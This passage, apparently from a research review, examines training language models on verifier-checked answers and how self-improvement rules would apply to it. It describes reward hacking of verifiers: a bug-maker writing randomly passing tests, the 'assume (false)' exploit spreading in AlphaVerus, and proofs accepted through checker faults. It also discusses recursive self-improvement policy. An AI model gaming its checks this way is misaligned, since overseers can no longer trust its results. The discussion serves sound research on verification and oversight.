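Pass@k can also overstate a starting model's ability. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would have a 23% chance of solving a given problem within 256 attempts and would nearly always solve it within 8,192. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) argues that pass@k at large k reflects chance as well as ability whenever few answers are possible. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) uses at most 32 attempts, partly because flawed reasoning is more likely to reach the right answer at least once when the number of attempts is very large.

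Pass@k is even harder to interpret on multiple-choice questions. Yao and colleagues found that GRPO lowered pass@256 from 100% to 90.6% on MMLU-Pro, a test with up to ten options per question. The trained model may only have stopped guessing, rather than lost knowledge, because a model that picked among ten options at random would almost always hit the right one in 256 attempts.

*INFUSER* (2026), a paper on a self-training method, leaves out purely multiple-choice tests for this reason. On four sets of mathematics problems, its trained version of Qwen3-8B-Base stayed ahead of the original up to 128 attempts, the most the researchers tried. On BBEH, a test of general reasoning, the original caught up after four attempts. Whether the original catches up, and after how many attempts, depends heavily on the task and the method.

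Guessing doesn't account for everything Yue's group found, since the curves also crossed in programming, where lucky guesses are rare. The researchers also read the solutions to the AIME 2024 problems that were hardest for their models. With one ambiguous case left out, the starting model produced at least one sound derivation for 5 of 6 problems, and the trained model for 4 of 6. These are very few problems, but they show that a starting model can reach some of its rare successes through sound reasoning.

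Even with guesses excluded, whether a model is "able" to solve a problem depends on how many attempts are allowed. A language model gives every possible text a nonzero probability, so with enough attempts it would write any proof. If it succeeds once in a million attempts, a developer has to generate about a million answers to get one that works, whereas an ordinary user needs only one or two tries if it succeeds half the time.

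Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any attempt is right, which assumes that something can pick out the right one. A starting model's score at 1,000 attempts therefore measures the model and an answer key together, and can't be credited to the model alone. Without the key, a user would have 1,000 answers and no way of knowing which to trust. RLVR "compiles" some of that joint ability into the model, in the term used by Kambhampati's group, so that the model can use it without a verifier.

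### Small models and short runs

Nearly all this evidence comes from small open models. The largest that Yue's group tested had 32 billion parameters, and the other comparisons used models with 14 billion or fewer. Many of the training runs were also short. Wang's group trained for 100 steps, and Zhang's group used the model from step 460, whereas DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps. R1-Zero's large gain on AIME 2024 is in average single-attempt accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the model learned to solve problems it couldn't solve before.

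Outsiders can't run the test on the leading closed models because it requires the model from before reinforcement learning, and developers normally give access only to the finished one. Developers also publish little about how long they train, on which tasks, or with which verifiers. Larger models could show less expansion than small ones because they can already do more when training starts, or they could show more because long training on tasks with many steps gives small improvements more room to multiply.

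## Who writes the tests, statements and simulators

In most of the experiments described so far, somebody had already supplied the answer key or tests that served as the verifier. Writing these by hand is slow. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) note in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* that a hand-curated collection of software problems has 2,400 tasks, while one built automatically from existing code has 50,000. Researchers who want more tasks than people can write now have models write them, and sometimes the checks as well.

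A verifier can be split into three parts. The task is the problem the generator has to solve. The specification is what counts as solving it, such as the expected outputs in unit tests, an answer key, or a theorem in a formal language. The execution compares an answer with the specification and returns a verdict. The execution can be free of any model's judgment even when a model wrote the task and the specification.

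Suppose one of the 1,000 programming problems in the running example asks for a tax calculator. The true rate is 22%, but the model has learned it as 20%. If a person looks up the rate and writes the tests, programs that use 20% fail, and training can correct the model's error. If the model writes the tests, the expected outputs are based on 20%. Even if the computer runs those tests flawlessly, programs that use 20% pass and correct ones fail.

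Simulators have the same weakness. A computer can solve the equations of flight exactly as written, but if a model wrote them and got the drag of a wing wrong, every simulated flight will be wrong. So how external a verifier is depends on how much of it came from a model and whether that part could be mistaken.

### A model that sets its own exercises

Some specifications are hard for a model to get wrong. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a model wrote short programs and inputs for them, and Python ran the programs to compute the outputs. The same model then had to predict a program's output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program from examples and a short description, and Python checked its answers.

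People chose the kinds of exercise and set the rules for what counted as valid. For example, a program had to run without errors and give the same output when run twice. They also supplied one starting program, which returns its input unchanged, and the model invented the rest.

Unlike the tax tests, these exercises don't depend on the model's judgment of what is correct. The correct output is whatever the program produces when it runs, and the model can write a program without predicting its output. Running the program in Python therefore gives the model information it could otherwise get only by working through the program itself. The short descriptions are an exception, because Zhao and colleagues placed no constraints on them. If a description is misleading, the model could fail the exercise by following it.

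Training raised the average score of Qwen2.5-7B-Coder on a set of coding and mathematics benchmarks from 40.2 to 50.4, 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on problems collected by people. Most of the improvement was in mathematics, where the average rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although this training used only code. Llama 3.1-8B gained 3.2 points, less than the 4.5 it gained from training on collected mathematics problems. Shao and colleagues had found that Qwen2.5 models can improve on mathematics even with random rewards, so crediting all of the Qwen gain to Python's checks would require a random-reward control.

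This kind of training is also limited in what it can teach. Wei and colleagues consider a person who learns only by interacting with a Python interpreter. That person could master every detail of Python but would never learn what real software contains.

### Bugs in real software

For that reason, Wei and colleagues, most of them at Meta, started from real software projects. In their system, Self-play SWE-RL, one model both creates bugs and repairs them. To create a bug, it deletes code or undoes an earlier change to the project. It then writes a script to run the project's tests and a parser to list which tests passed. Finally, it removes or weakens some tests so that they no longer catch the bug. To repair the bug, the model sees what is missing from the weakened tests and uses this as a description of how the code should behave. The system restores the original test files before grading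 the repair.

Here the model wrote the task and some of the execution software, including the parser that determines whether a test counts as passed. Its control over the specification was limited because the test files had to exist in the original project. The system also rejected any bug that failed a series of checks. Enough tests had to pass on the original code and fail on the broken code, and restoring any one of the changed files had to make at least one failing test pass.

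Self-play training improved a 32-billion-parameter model by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, and by 7.8 points on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. Throughout training, the model scored higher than a copy trained on the same projects with bug reports and tests that people had written or curated. This suggests that a model can replace people in writing the tasks, but self-play still relied on the projects' existing tests, so the result doesn't show that a model can write those too.

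Wei and colleagues explain what could go wrong if the bug-maker wrote its own tests. Their system rewards the bug-maker for bugs that are hard but not impossible to repair. It earns 0.775 points for a bug that one of 8 attempts fixes, and loses 0.8 points for a bug that every attempt or no attempt fixes. A bug-maker with control over the tests could write one that passes at random about a fifth of the time, whatever the repair. It would keep earning close to the maximum reward, and the repairer would learn nothing. The test would still be executed externally, but it would accept right and wrong repairs equally often, so $t = f$ in the odds rule and filtering would not raise the share of correct repairs.

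Fixing the tests doesn't completely remove the problem. The bug-maker could hide a random failure in the program itself and scramble the code so thoroughly that no repairer could find it. The researchers present these strategies as theoretical, not observed. They recommend keeping the bug-maker close to real code and not training it long enough to discover them.

### Wrong statements and wrong proofs

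Formal mathematics has the most reliable verifiers of all, but someone still has to write the statements to be proved. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind did this for AlphaProof. A model based on Google's Gemini translated about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean, a language with its own proof checker. It produced many versions of each problem, for a total of about 80 million statements. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove them, and Lean checked its work. Translating the problems took about 100,000 days of computing on Google's TPU chips, compared with 80,000 for training AlphaProof on the resulting statements.

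The translator's training data began with about 2,500 problems that experts translated by hand. The team expanded this to about 70,000 examples by keeping new translations that a small version of AlphaProof could prove equivalent to known correct ones. On 50 representative problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a panel of Lean experts judged 60% of the final translator's statements correct. The rate was 81% in algebra but only 33% in combinatorics.

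Hubert and colleagues also trained AlphaProof on the mistranslations. A wrong statement with a correct proof does little harm in this kind of training. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If a translator wrote "some" instead of "every", AlphaProof could prove the new statement immediately, because 4 = 2 + 2, and Lean would correctly accept the proof. This would not settle Goldbach's conjecture, but AlphaProof would have learned nothing false. If the mistranslation is false, AlphaProof can learn from disproving it.

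A wrong proof that the checker accepts is much more serious, because the model then learns an invalid step. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a model could "prove" any statement if the checker accepted a proof of one. A fault in the checker or an extra assumption in the proof could cause this. AlphaProof's training software used private assumptions as placeholders for unfinished parts of a proof, so the team ran each finished proof through the standard version of Lean and confirmed that it relied only on Lean's three standard axioms.

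AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems at the 2024 IMO. Experts had translated the five problems into formal statements by hand, so in the best-known result people wrote the specification as well as the task. In a side experiment, the automatic translator correctly translated three of the five, the same three that AlphaProof solved.

Wrong specifications are a bigger problem in programming than in theorem proving. A theorem prover can practice on almost any statement, because the goal is to learn how to prove things. A model learning to write tax software should also learn the correct tax rate, or at least learn to do what the customer asked.

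In *AlphaVerus*, Aggarwal, Parno and Welleck (2024) worked with programs that come with proofs. They used Verus, a tool that checks whether a program meets its specification for every possible input, not just those in a test suite. They had a Llama model with 70 billion parameters translate 562 programs into a form that Verus can check. The model also had to translate each program's specification, and Verus can't check whether a specification matches what the programmer meant. For example, if the specification of a sorting function leaves out the length of the result, a program that always returns an empty list may satisfy it.

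That is a wrong statement with a correct proof. AlphaVerus also ran into something close to a wrong proof that the checker accepts, because Verus has a debugging command, "assume (false)", that makes any program pass. The researchers used three filters to catch such cases. One searches the text for commands of this kind. Another uses a model to compare the translation with the original program. The third uses a model to look for a trivial program that satisfies the specification, and discards the specification if the model finds one. When the researchers turned the filters off in a test on 100 programs, the command appeared in one accepted program at first and soon in all of them.

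With the filters on, the system kept 247 translated programs. Aggarwal and colleagues put samples of these in the model's prompt instead of training on them. AlphaVerus is therefore not strictly a verified loop, but it depends on its verifier in the same way. On 85 functions with human-written specifications, the examples raised the model's success rate within 256 attempts from 11.8% to 27.1%. The rate reached 32.9% when the model could also use Verus's error messages to repair its programs.

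The filters weaken the claim that AlphaVerus is externally verified. A trivial solution proves that a specification is too weak, but a specification can still be wrong when the system doesn't find one. The system relies on a model to catch those errors by comparing each translation with the original, so every program it keeps has passed both a formal checker and a model judge.

### Judges that learn from an answer key

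Researchers can also keep the specification external and have a model carry out the check. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to judge whether their own answers to mathematics problems were correct, using labels from a simple program that compared each answer with the answer key. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, improved its accuracy in judging another model's solutions from 45.6% to 62.3%, compared with 46.0% after ordinary training on solving the problems.

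The trained judges also became better at solving problems. Averaged over six benchmarks, the smallest model scored 21.7% after learning only to judge and 20.2% after learning only to solve. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the figures were 38.4% and 38.9%. The reward came from the answer key in both kinds of training, so these results aren't evidence that a model can improve without one.

An answer key can show a judge that a solution is wrong, but not where it goes wrong. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (May 2026) addresses this by training a model to match the criticism that a copy of itself gives when shown the reference solution.

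The test used science problems that Qwen3-8B had failed in all of its initial attempts. On a fresh attempt, the model solved 1.5% of them. When it could revise its answers in response to criticism from an untrained copy of itself, it solved 2.1%, and with criticism from the trained copy it solved 21.0%. The critic had no reference solutions during the test, but it had learned to find mistakes entirely by comparing answers with such solutions.

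They then used the critic to train a model on mathematics after ordinary RLVR had stopped helping. The model's accuracy when answering without criticism rose from 23.7% to 31.2%. With an untrained critic it rose to 29.8%, so most of the gain came from practice at revising answers rather than from the critic's training. In both cases the final reward depended on the known answer.

DeepSeekMath-V2, a model DeepSeek released in 2025, also has a trained verifier. According to *Self-Trained Verification*, a second model, trained on human feedback, grades the verifier's criticisms. The paper reports little benefit from a similar method that used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as the grader. The researchers didn't have DeepSeek's own grader, so the result is weak evidence of how well the original method works.

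Simonds and colleagues used a model for every part of the training loop. Qwen2.5-7B wrote about 9,000 integration problems and solved them, and a fixed copy of it judged the solutions. The trained model scored 43% on problems from a university integration contest, which the researchers describe as an 8% improvement. They used formal checks only to measure the result. The table compares this loop with the others.

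| System | Who wrote the task | Where the specification came from | What carries out the check | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof | People | A model's translation into Lean | Lean | Three of five non-geometry problems at the 2024 IMO |
| Absolute Zero | A model | A model's programs, with outputs computed by Python | Python | Average score up from 40.2 to 50.4 |
| Self-play SWE-RL | A model, using real software | The software's existing tests, selected by a model | A computer, with a script and parser written by a model | Up 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified |
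| AlphaVerus | People | A model's translation, filtered by rules and models | Verus | Success rate up from 11.8% to 32.9% |
| Self-trained verification | Existing problem sets | Reference solutions and answers | A model for criticism, an answer key for the reward | Hardest science problems up from 1.5% to 21.0% |
| Judges trained by Chen and colleagues | Existing problem sets | An answer key | A model, trained on labels from the key | Judging accuracy up from 45.6% to 62.3% |
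| Integration loop of Simonds and colleagues | A model | Nothing written down, left to the judge | A model | 43% on contest problems |

The results measure different things, so they aren't a basis for ranking the systems. The other columns don't give a clear ranking either. AlphaProof and AlphaVerus have the same entries in nearly every column, but a mistranslation can ruin AlphaVerus, while AlphaProof can learn from one.

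### People make mistakes too

Specifications written by people can be faulty. People had checked all 500 problems in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. The Decoder, in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, reports that OpenAI audited 138 of them in February 2026 and found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI had picked problems that models often failed, so the rate for the whole set is probably lower. But even if the other 362 problems had no faulty tests, about 82 of the 500, or 16%, would.

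In formal mathematics, too, Hubert and colleagues found mistakes in two widely used collections of problems, miniF2F and PutnamBench. Some statements in miniF2F were false, and others had contradictory assumptions, so anything could be proved from them.

Tests that reject correct programs lower $t$ in the odds rule but don't raise $f$. If a developer fine-tunes only on accepted programs, these tests reduce the amount of training data but not its accuracy. They do more harm in reinforcement learning, which also pushes the model away from the correct programs that failed. If a test requires a detail that isn't in the problem statement, such as the exact wording of an error message, training rewards the model for guessing that detail.

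When a person writes a test, any errors in it are less likely to favour the generator's usual wrong answers than when a model writes it, because people don't usually make the same mistakes as the generator. Using a different model to write the tests may help for the same reason, though two models trained on similar texts may well have learned the same wrong tax rate.

It isn't clear how much developers of the leading commercial models now rely on model-written environments. Google DeepMind and Meta have built such systems for research, AlphaProof and Self-play SWE-RL respectively, but neither paper reports what share of the tasks or tests used to train the companies' commercial models came from a model.

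### What an inspector would need to check

To judge whether a loop is externally verified in any useful sense, an inspector would have to examine the execution, trace the specifications to their source, and check whether they are right. An inspector who looked only at the execution would approve a loop whose tests pass at random.

An inspector could check even a collection as large as the 80 million Lean statements by having experts compare a random sample of accepted answers with the original tasks, not with the specifications that the loop used. If 300 sampled answers contain no mistakes, the error rate among accepted answers is below 1% with about 95% confidence, however large the collection is. The inspector would also need a sample of rejected answers, since faults like those in SWE-bench Verified show up only there. A loop that keeps writing new specifications would need repeated sampling.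 In AlphaVerus without its filters, the first faulty program was a single case that a small sample could easily have missed.

The inspector would also need to know what the model can change. In Self-play SWE-RL, the model writes both the test script and the parser, so someone has to confirm that the parser reports failures as failures. Test files, answer keys and a proof checker's axioms also need protection from changes by the model in training. The inspector would also have to find every point where a model decides what to keep, including filters that run before or after the formal check.

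A single label won't always describe who wrote and checked the training material. For AlphaProof, people wrote the problems, a model translated them, experts found 60% of a small sample of translations correct, and Lean checked every proof. Calling it "externally verified" would describe only the Lean check.

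## What rules on AI improving AI say about verified training

A self-improvement rule is any law, treaty proposal or company policy that forbids, delays or sets conditions on the use of AI to improve AI. Most of these rules are still proposals, and many respond to the prospect of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems that then do the same. Verified training, such as training a model on programs that passed their tests, is more ordinary. Some rules apply according to the work the AI does, others according to what the resulting model can do, and others according to the amount of computing power or kind of research that goes into it.

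A rule might treat different versions of the running example differently, even if they all use the same unit tests. In the simplest version, people write the 1,000 problems and their tests, a model writes programs, and the developer trains it on the ones that pass. The developer could also have a newly finished model write programs for training the next model, write the tests, or grade the answers. In the most automated version, an AI system could choose the problems, start the training and deploy the new model without asking anyone.

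### How close this is to recursive self-improvement

*Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the research organisation RAND, introduces a taxonomy of the activities relevant to recursive self-improvement. It reports that AI systems already automate significant parts of AI research, but that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. A verified loop does neither if people choose the problems and the training method. Absolute Zero, in which a model wrote its own programming exercises, comes somewhat closer, though people still decided what kinds of exercise it could write and how to train on them.

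*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers and classifies them by what the system improves (its behaviour in use, the model itself through training, the evaluator, or the research process) and by how far the loop runs without people. A verified loop belongs with the systems that improve the model through training. It can have almost any degree of autonomy, because an external verifier can replace a human grader as easily as it can replace a model judge.

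The survey separates bounded self-refinement, which industry already practises, from open-ended recursive self-improvement, which it describes as still limited by the need for grounding. If grounding means contact with something outside the model, an external verifier is one way to supply it. On that reading, a loop with an external verifier could still count as open-ended, and an open-ended loop might well need one.

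*AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post, also mentions grading in its three-stage explanation of AI improving AI. In the first stage, people design the experiments, write the code and grade the results, with AI helping. In the second, where Parekh places the industry now, AI does most of the work under supervision. In the third, AI designs, trains and tests its successor with no human involved. Unit tests are hard to place in these stages because they let results be graded without a person or an AI judging them.

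### The proposed waiting period

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an outline for legislation on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models and the companies that build them. Its five principles include "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement" (Amodei, 2026). The speed limit is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days. During that time, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, a new frontier model with significantly greater capabilities could not contribute to research aimed at improving future models. Amodei compared the wait to a "control rod", the part of a nuclear reactor that slows the reaction (quoted by Gupta in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*).

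Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that the essay names no bill text, sponsor or committee for the proposed speed limit. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that the law would apply only to frontier companies, that a qualified agency could lengthen the wait, and that safety work would be exempt. It also reports that Amodei distinguishes between using AI to help with development and full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI builds its successor without human participation. The waiting period would still restrict much of the AI-assisted development in order to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

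None of these accounts mentions generating or grading training data, so whether the wait covers either depends on how the eventual law describes the forbidden use. Mathur's description refers to research, and a company might say that producing training data by an established method is manufacturing, not research. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* describes a broader version, in which a company could not use the model to enhance the capabilities of future frontier models. That wording would cover a new model that writes 8,000 programs for its successor to learn from, because the programs would enhance the successor's capabilities.

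Under the broader wording, the source of the verdict matters less than whether the new model contributes to the process. If the new model writes the programs and external unit tests select them, the new model has still contributed. If an older model writes the programs and the new model only grades them, the developer could replace the new model with unit tests and continue during the waiting period. The external verifier would help the developer comply only because it made the new model unnecessary. Unit tests written by the new model during the waiting period would not help, because the new model would still be contributing.

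### When the clock starts

Anthropic has adopted a shorter version for itself. For the first 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model for research to improve upcoming models, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Parekh notes that Amodei calls the company's voluntary steps experiments, not permanent commitments, though The Straits Times reports that Anthropic may lengthen the wait.

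The words "after training" do not cover a large part of verified training. In RLVR, the model changes thousands of times before training ends. DeepSeek's R1-Zero was trained for 10,400 steps, and under a rule of this kind, the rule's time period would have started only after the last one. A developer could also delay that start by continuing to train one model instead of starting another, unless the rule defined when training ends.

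It is harder to say how the proposal would apply to training loops that work in rounds. Singh and colleagues used the model from each round to write the answers for the next. If each round legally produced a new model, three rounds would involve two handovers and at least 120 days of waiting at the lower end of Amodei's range. But the proposal concerns models with significantly greater capabilities, and the third round raised the mathematics score only from 41% to 41.9%, which would hardly qualify. Many small gains could therefore add up to a large one without ever triggering a wait. A regulator could prevent this by comparing each round with the last model that did trigger a wait, but the accounts of the proposal don't include such a rule.

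### The exemption for safety work

Anthropic's trial exempts some work based on its purpose. Mathur reports that the restriction will not apply to work on security, safety and alignment (making a model pursue the aims its developers intend) once the company has cleared a model for internal use.

An external verifier's results don't show what purpose a training loop serves. For example, a model could learn to repair security holes using a test that checks whether an attack still works after each repair. The test would give the same results whether a safety team or a capabilities team ran it. The training is security work, but it may also make the model better at programming, including programming that speeds up AI research.

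Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself draws the line between capabilities work and safety work. According to the post, Amodei's essay says an evaluator could judge the line, but doesn't say that anyone will check the 14 days, record which jobs used the new model, or publish the record. That makes it hard to know how the company classifies a given training loop.

As evidence for the speed limit, the post cites METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR reported that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, and attributed most of the speed-up to the company's own use of AI. Most of that gain came from AI assisting researchers, for which a waiting period makes obvious sense. The figure doesn't show how much came from models writing or grading training data.

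### Red lines on autonomy

Other proposals also depend on the AI's role but set the boundary at human involvement. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, produced a statement in Beijing in March 2024 with a red line that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. This includes creating new systems of similar or greater ability. The statement has no legal force.

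A developer who chooses the 1,000 problems, starts the run and decides whether to use the result has given both approval and assistance, so the red line permits the ordinary verified loop. It would also permit the same loop with a model judge. A system that chooses its own problems and starts its own training would cross the line, even if a flawless proof checker supplied every verdict. A loop that a person approves once and then leaves running for months is harder to classify, because the red line requires assistance as well as approval but, as a single sentence, can't specify how much assistance is enough.

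Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who took part in those dialogues, called in September 2026 for a ban on fully autonomous recursive self-improvement. Because of the word "fully", the ban would not apply to any loop in which people still make the important decisions, no matter who or what checks the answers. This makes it the narrowest of the proposals about the AI's role.

*A Narrow Path*, a plan that the campaign group ControlAI published in 2024, proposes a much broader rule. It would prohibit AIs that improve other AIs, as one of several measures to prevent superintelligence. Read literally, this would cover a model whose accepted programs become another model's training data, even if an external test decides which programs to accept, because the programs still come from an AI. If the first model were exempt because a person uses it as a tool to improve the second, almost any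 AI research that a person supervises would be exempt too.

### Rules about what a model can do

According to Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their bill of the same name would prohibit any person or entity from developing or deploying artificial superintelligence. The bill's definition covers any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone can easily modify to do so. It also covers any system capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. Violators would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face what the summary calls the corporate death penalty.

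The summary doesn't list AI developing AI as a separate offence. The ban would cover a verified loop if it produced a system of either kind, and the definition doesn't mention where the verdicts come from. The words "can easily be modified" could also extend the ban to a model before the loop runs. Morris and colleagues improved a model's mathematics scores by training only 13 numbers. If a short verified run could lift a model over the bill's threshold, a prosecutor could argue that the model already met the definition before the run. A court would then have to decide whether training counts as an easy modification, and whether it still does if the tests took years to write.

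The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has established clear rules and review processes. The pause would probably stop all training of advanced models, including verified training, because training a model is development in the ordinary sense of the word. Which models the pause covers depends on how the bill defines "advanced".

Amodei has also proposed legislation with capability rules of this sort. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that in June he called for mandatory testing for risks including automated research and development. The November outline adds a rule that would block training or deployment when a model crosses certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Diario TI notes that the essay proposes no values for these thresholds. If a verified loop took a model past a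 threshold without those safety improvements, the rule would apply regardless of how the loop checked answers.

A draft bill that Anthropic had promoted in Congress set a very different trigger. According to Tech Trenches' description of the leaked text, only the Commerce Department could seek a court order against a model, and it would have to show an imminent danger of over $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. A loop that only accelerated AI research would not meet that test.

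Company frameworks also mostly set their thresholds by capability. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework has a category for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" level if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career research engineer would have in 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it can do the work of a superhuman research scientist, or if it brings about a generational improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. A verified training loop could contribute to that speed. Because the framework measures the effect on research, OpenAI wouldn't have to determine whether the tests or the model caused the improvement.

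### A limit that post-training can escape

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, which developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. If predicting a text costs the model an average of $H$ bits per token, its perplexity is

$$2^H.$$

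A model that needs one bit per token has a perplexity of 2, and a better predictor has a lower one.

In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) examined a simple version in which developers would train no model with lower perplexity than today's models for at least the next few months. They concluded that this would be good, but not as good as other ways to slow development. One of their objections is that developers could game the measure. For example, a company could build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z, which would predict ordinary text badly and so have high perplexity.

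Verified training falls outside the simple version of the proposal even when developers aren't trying to evade it. Pachocki lists advances outside pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text, as a difficulty for the proposal. RLVR usually comes later, and it can turn a model that solves few competition problems into one that solves many without improving its prediction of ordinary text. Training with a model judge could fall outside the proposal in the same way, so this gap doesn't depend on the verifier being external. Pachocki's reference to "other measurements" may be an attempt to close it.

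### Rules about computing power and research

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, drafted an international agreement in 2025 to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence. It would bind a coalition led by the United States and China. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, cites it as one possible deal and argues that Dario Amodei relies too little on international coordination. No government has adopted the agreement.

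The draft agreement defines a training run as any computation that optimises a model's parameters. Its examples include repeated self-play, as well as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the two common ways to update a model in a verified loop. It would ban training runs above $10^{24}$ arithmetic operations and post-training (further training of an existing model) above $10^{23}$.

R1-Zero shows how a real loop compares with these limits. It made about 5.3 million attempts. Suppose they averaged 8,000 tokens. DeepSeek's model uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token, and a common rule of thumb allows 2 operations per parameter to generate a token and 6 to train on it. The loop then used roughly

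$$5.3\times10^{6} \times 8{,}000 \times 37\times10^{9} \times 8 \approx 1.3\times10^{22}$$

operations, about an eighth of the limit on post-training. The starting model is another matter. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which by the same rule took about $3.3\times10^{24}$ operations, more than three times the limit on training runs. The agreement would have banned the pre-training and allowed the loop that produced R1-Zero's large gain in mathematics.

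The draft deals with this partly through its second restriction, which would prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. This could prohibit work on a more effective verified loop at any scale, though probably not running a known loop on a small model. An external verifier adds only its own operations to the operation count, but the research restriction would also cover new external verifiers if they advanced progress towards superintelligence.

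The European Union's AI Act, which is already law, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model and reduce the risks. The count of operations includes synthetic data generation as well as pre-training and fine-tuning, according to a recital, one of the introductory paragraphs that guide the Act's interpretation. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025, which don't bind the courts, take the same approach.

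Verified training therefore adds to the total. The recital refers to activities intended to enhance a model's capabilities. On a natural reading, these include generating the 7,000 rejected programs in the running example, because the developer produced all 8,000 for that purpose. Counting only the accepted programs would leave out seven eighths of the work. For R1-Zero, the loop would add only about 0.4% to the operations already used for the starting model, and the total would remain well under the threshold.

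Producing synthetic data sometimes takes more computing than training on it, as it did for AlphaProof, whose problems had to be translated into formal statements. AlphaProof is a specialised prover, so the rules for general-purpose models may not apply to it. But if a general-purpose model had the same balance, counting the computing used to produce its synthetic data would more than double its training compute total. The Act attaches duties to such a model but doesn't forbid the training loop or make the developer wait.

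### The readings compared

The table shows how each text would apply to an ordinary verified loop, in which people choose the problems and start the training. The reading of the Sanders–Casar bill is based on the sponsors' summary.

| Text | Status | Would it cover the loop? | Does an external verifier matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's wait of 60 to 90 days | Proposal for a law | Yes, if a new frontier model writes data for later models and "research" includes this; probably not while a model is still in training | Only if it replaces the new model as judge |
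| Anthropic's wait of 14 days | Company policy, on trial | As above, with safety work exempt | As above |
| Red line from the International Dialogues on AI Safety | Scientists' statement | No, if people approve and assist | No |
| Bengio's ban | Proposal | No, because the loop isn't fully autonomous | No |
| *A Narrow Path* | Proposal | Probably, on a literal reading | No |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bill | Yes, if it produces superintelligence or falls under the pause on advanced AI | No |
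| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, 2025 version | Company policy | Only through the capabilities of the model involved | No |
| Pachocki's limit, in its simple form | Proposal | Usually not, if the loop comes after pre-training | No |
| MIRI researchers' agreement | Draft treaty | Yes, above the limits on computation or as restricted research | No |
| EU AI Act, with the Commission's guidelines | Law, with non-binding guidance | Yes, its computation counts towards the threshold | No |

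A regulator would struggle to apply several of these rules using what companies now publish. Sarma and colleagues found no systematic reporting from frontier labs on how much of their research AI performs, how much computing power goes to AI-directed experiments, or how much of the improvement in models comes from AI's ideas. A company could fairly easily report how many operations a verified loop used. To show that a new model had no part in the loop for 60 days, it would also need records of which model wrote each problem, test and answer.

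## Whether an external verifier should earn an exemption

None of the laws, treaties and policies described so far exempts a training loop because an external verifier judged the answers. A legislator could add such an exemption, though the idea has no well-known advocate. Silver and Sutton attribute improvement to the environment, and Kambhampati's group describes training as compiling the verifier into the model, but neither proposes special legal treatment for verified training. The case for an exemption has to be built from views like theirs, and most of the arguments against it have not been published either.

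### The case for an exemption

An apprentice programmer writes a program, runs it, sees it fail and tries again. Few people would worry about that kind of self-improvement, because running the program shows the apprentice what went wrong. A model trained on programs that passed their unit tests learns in a similar way. A verified loop like this has an outside source of correction, which answers one fear about AI improving AI, that a system will get better only by its own standards.

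A rule without an exemption might also cover far too much. CityNews' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) reports that some AI companies define recursive self-improvement as fully autonomous improvement, while others include any feedback from AI on improving a model. A law that used the broader definition could cover AlphaZero, which learned from games against itself, and AlphaProof, which learned from proofs it had found. It would also cover most current training of reasoning models, because RLVR trains a model on its own attempts. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, says in the same article that a kind of recursive self-improvement has been going on for years, because developers use one generation of models to write code for the next.

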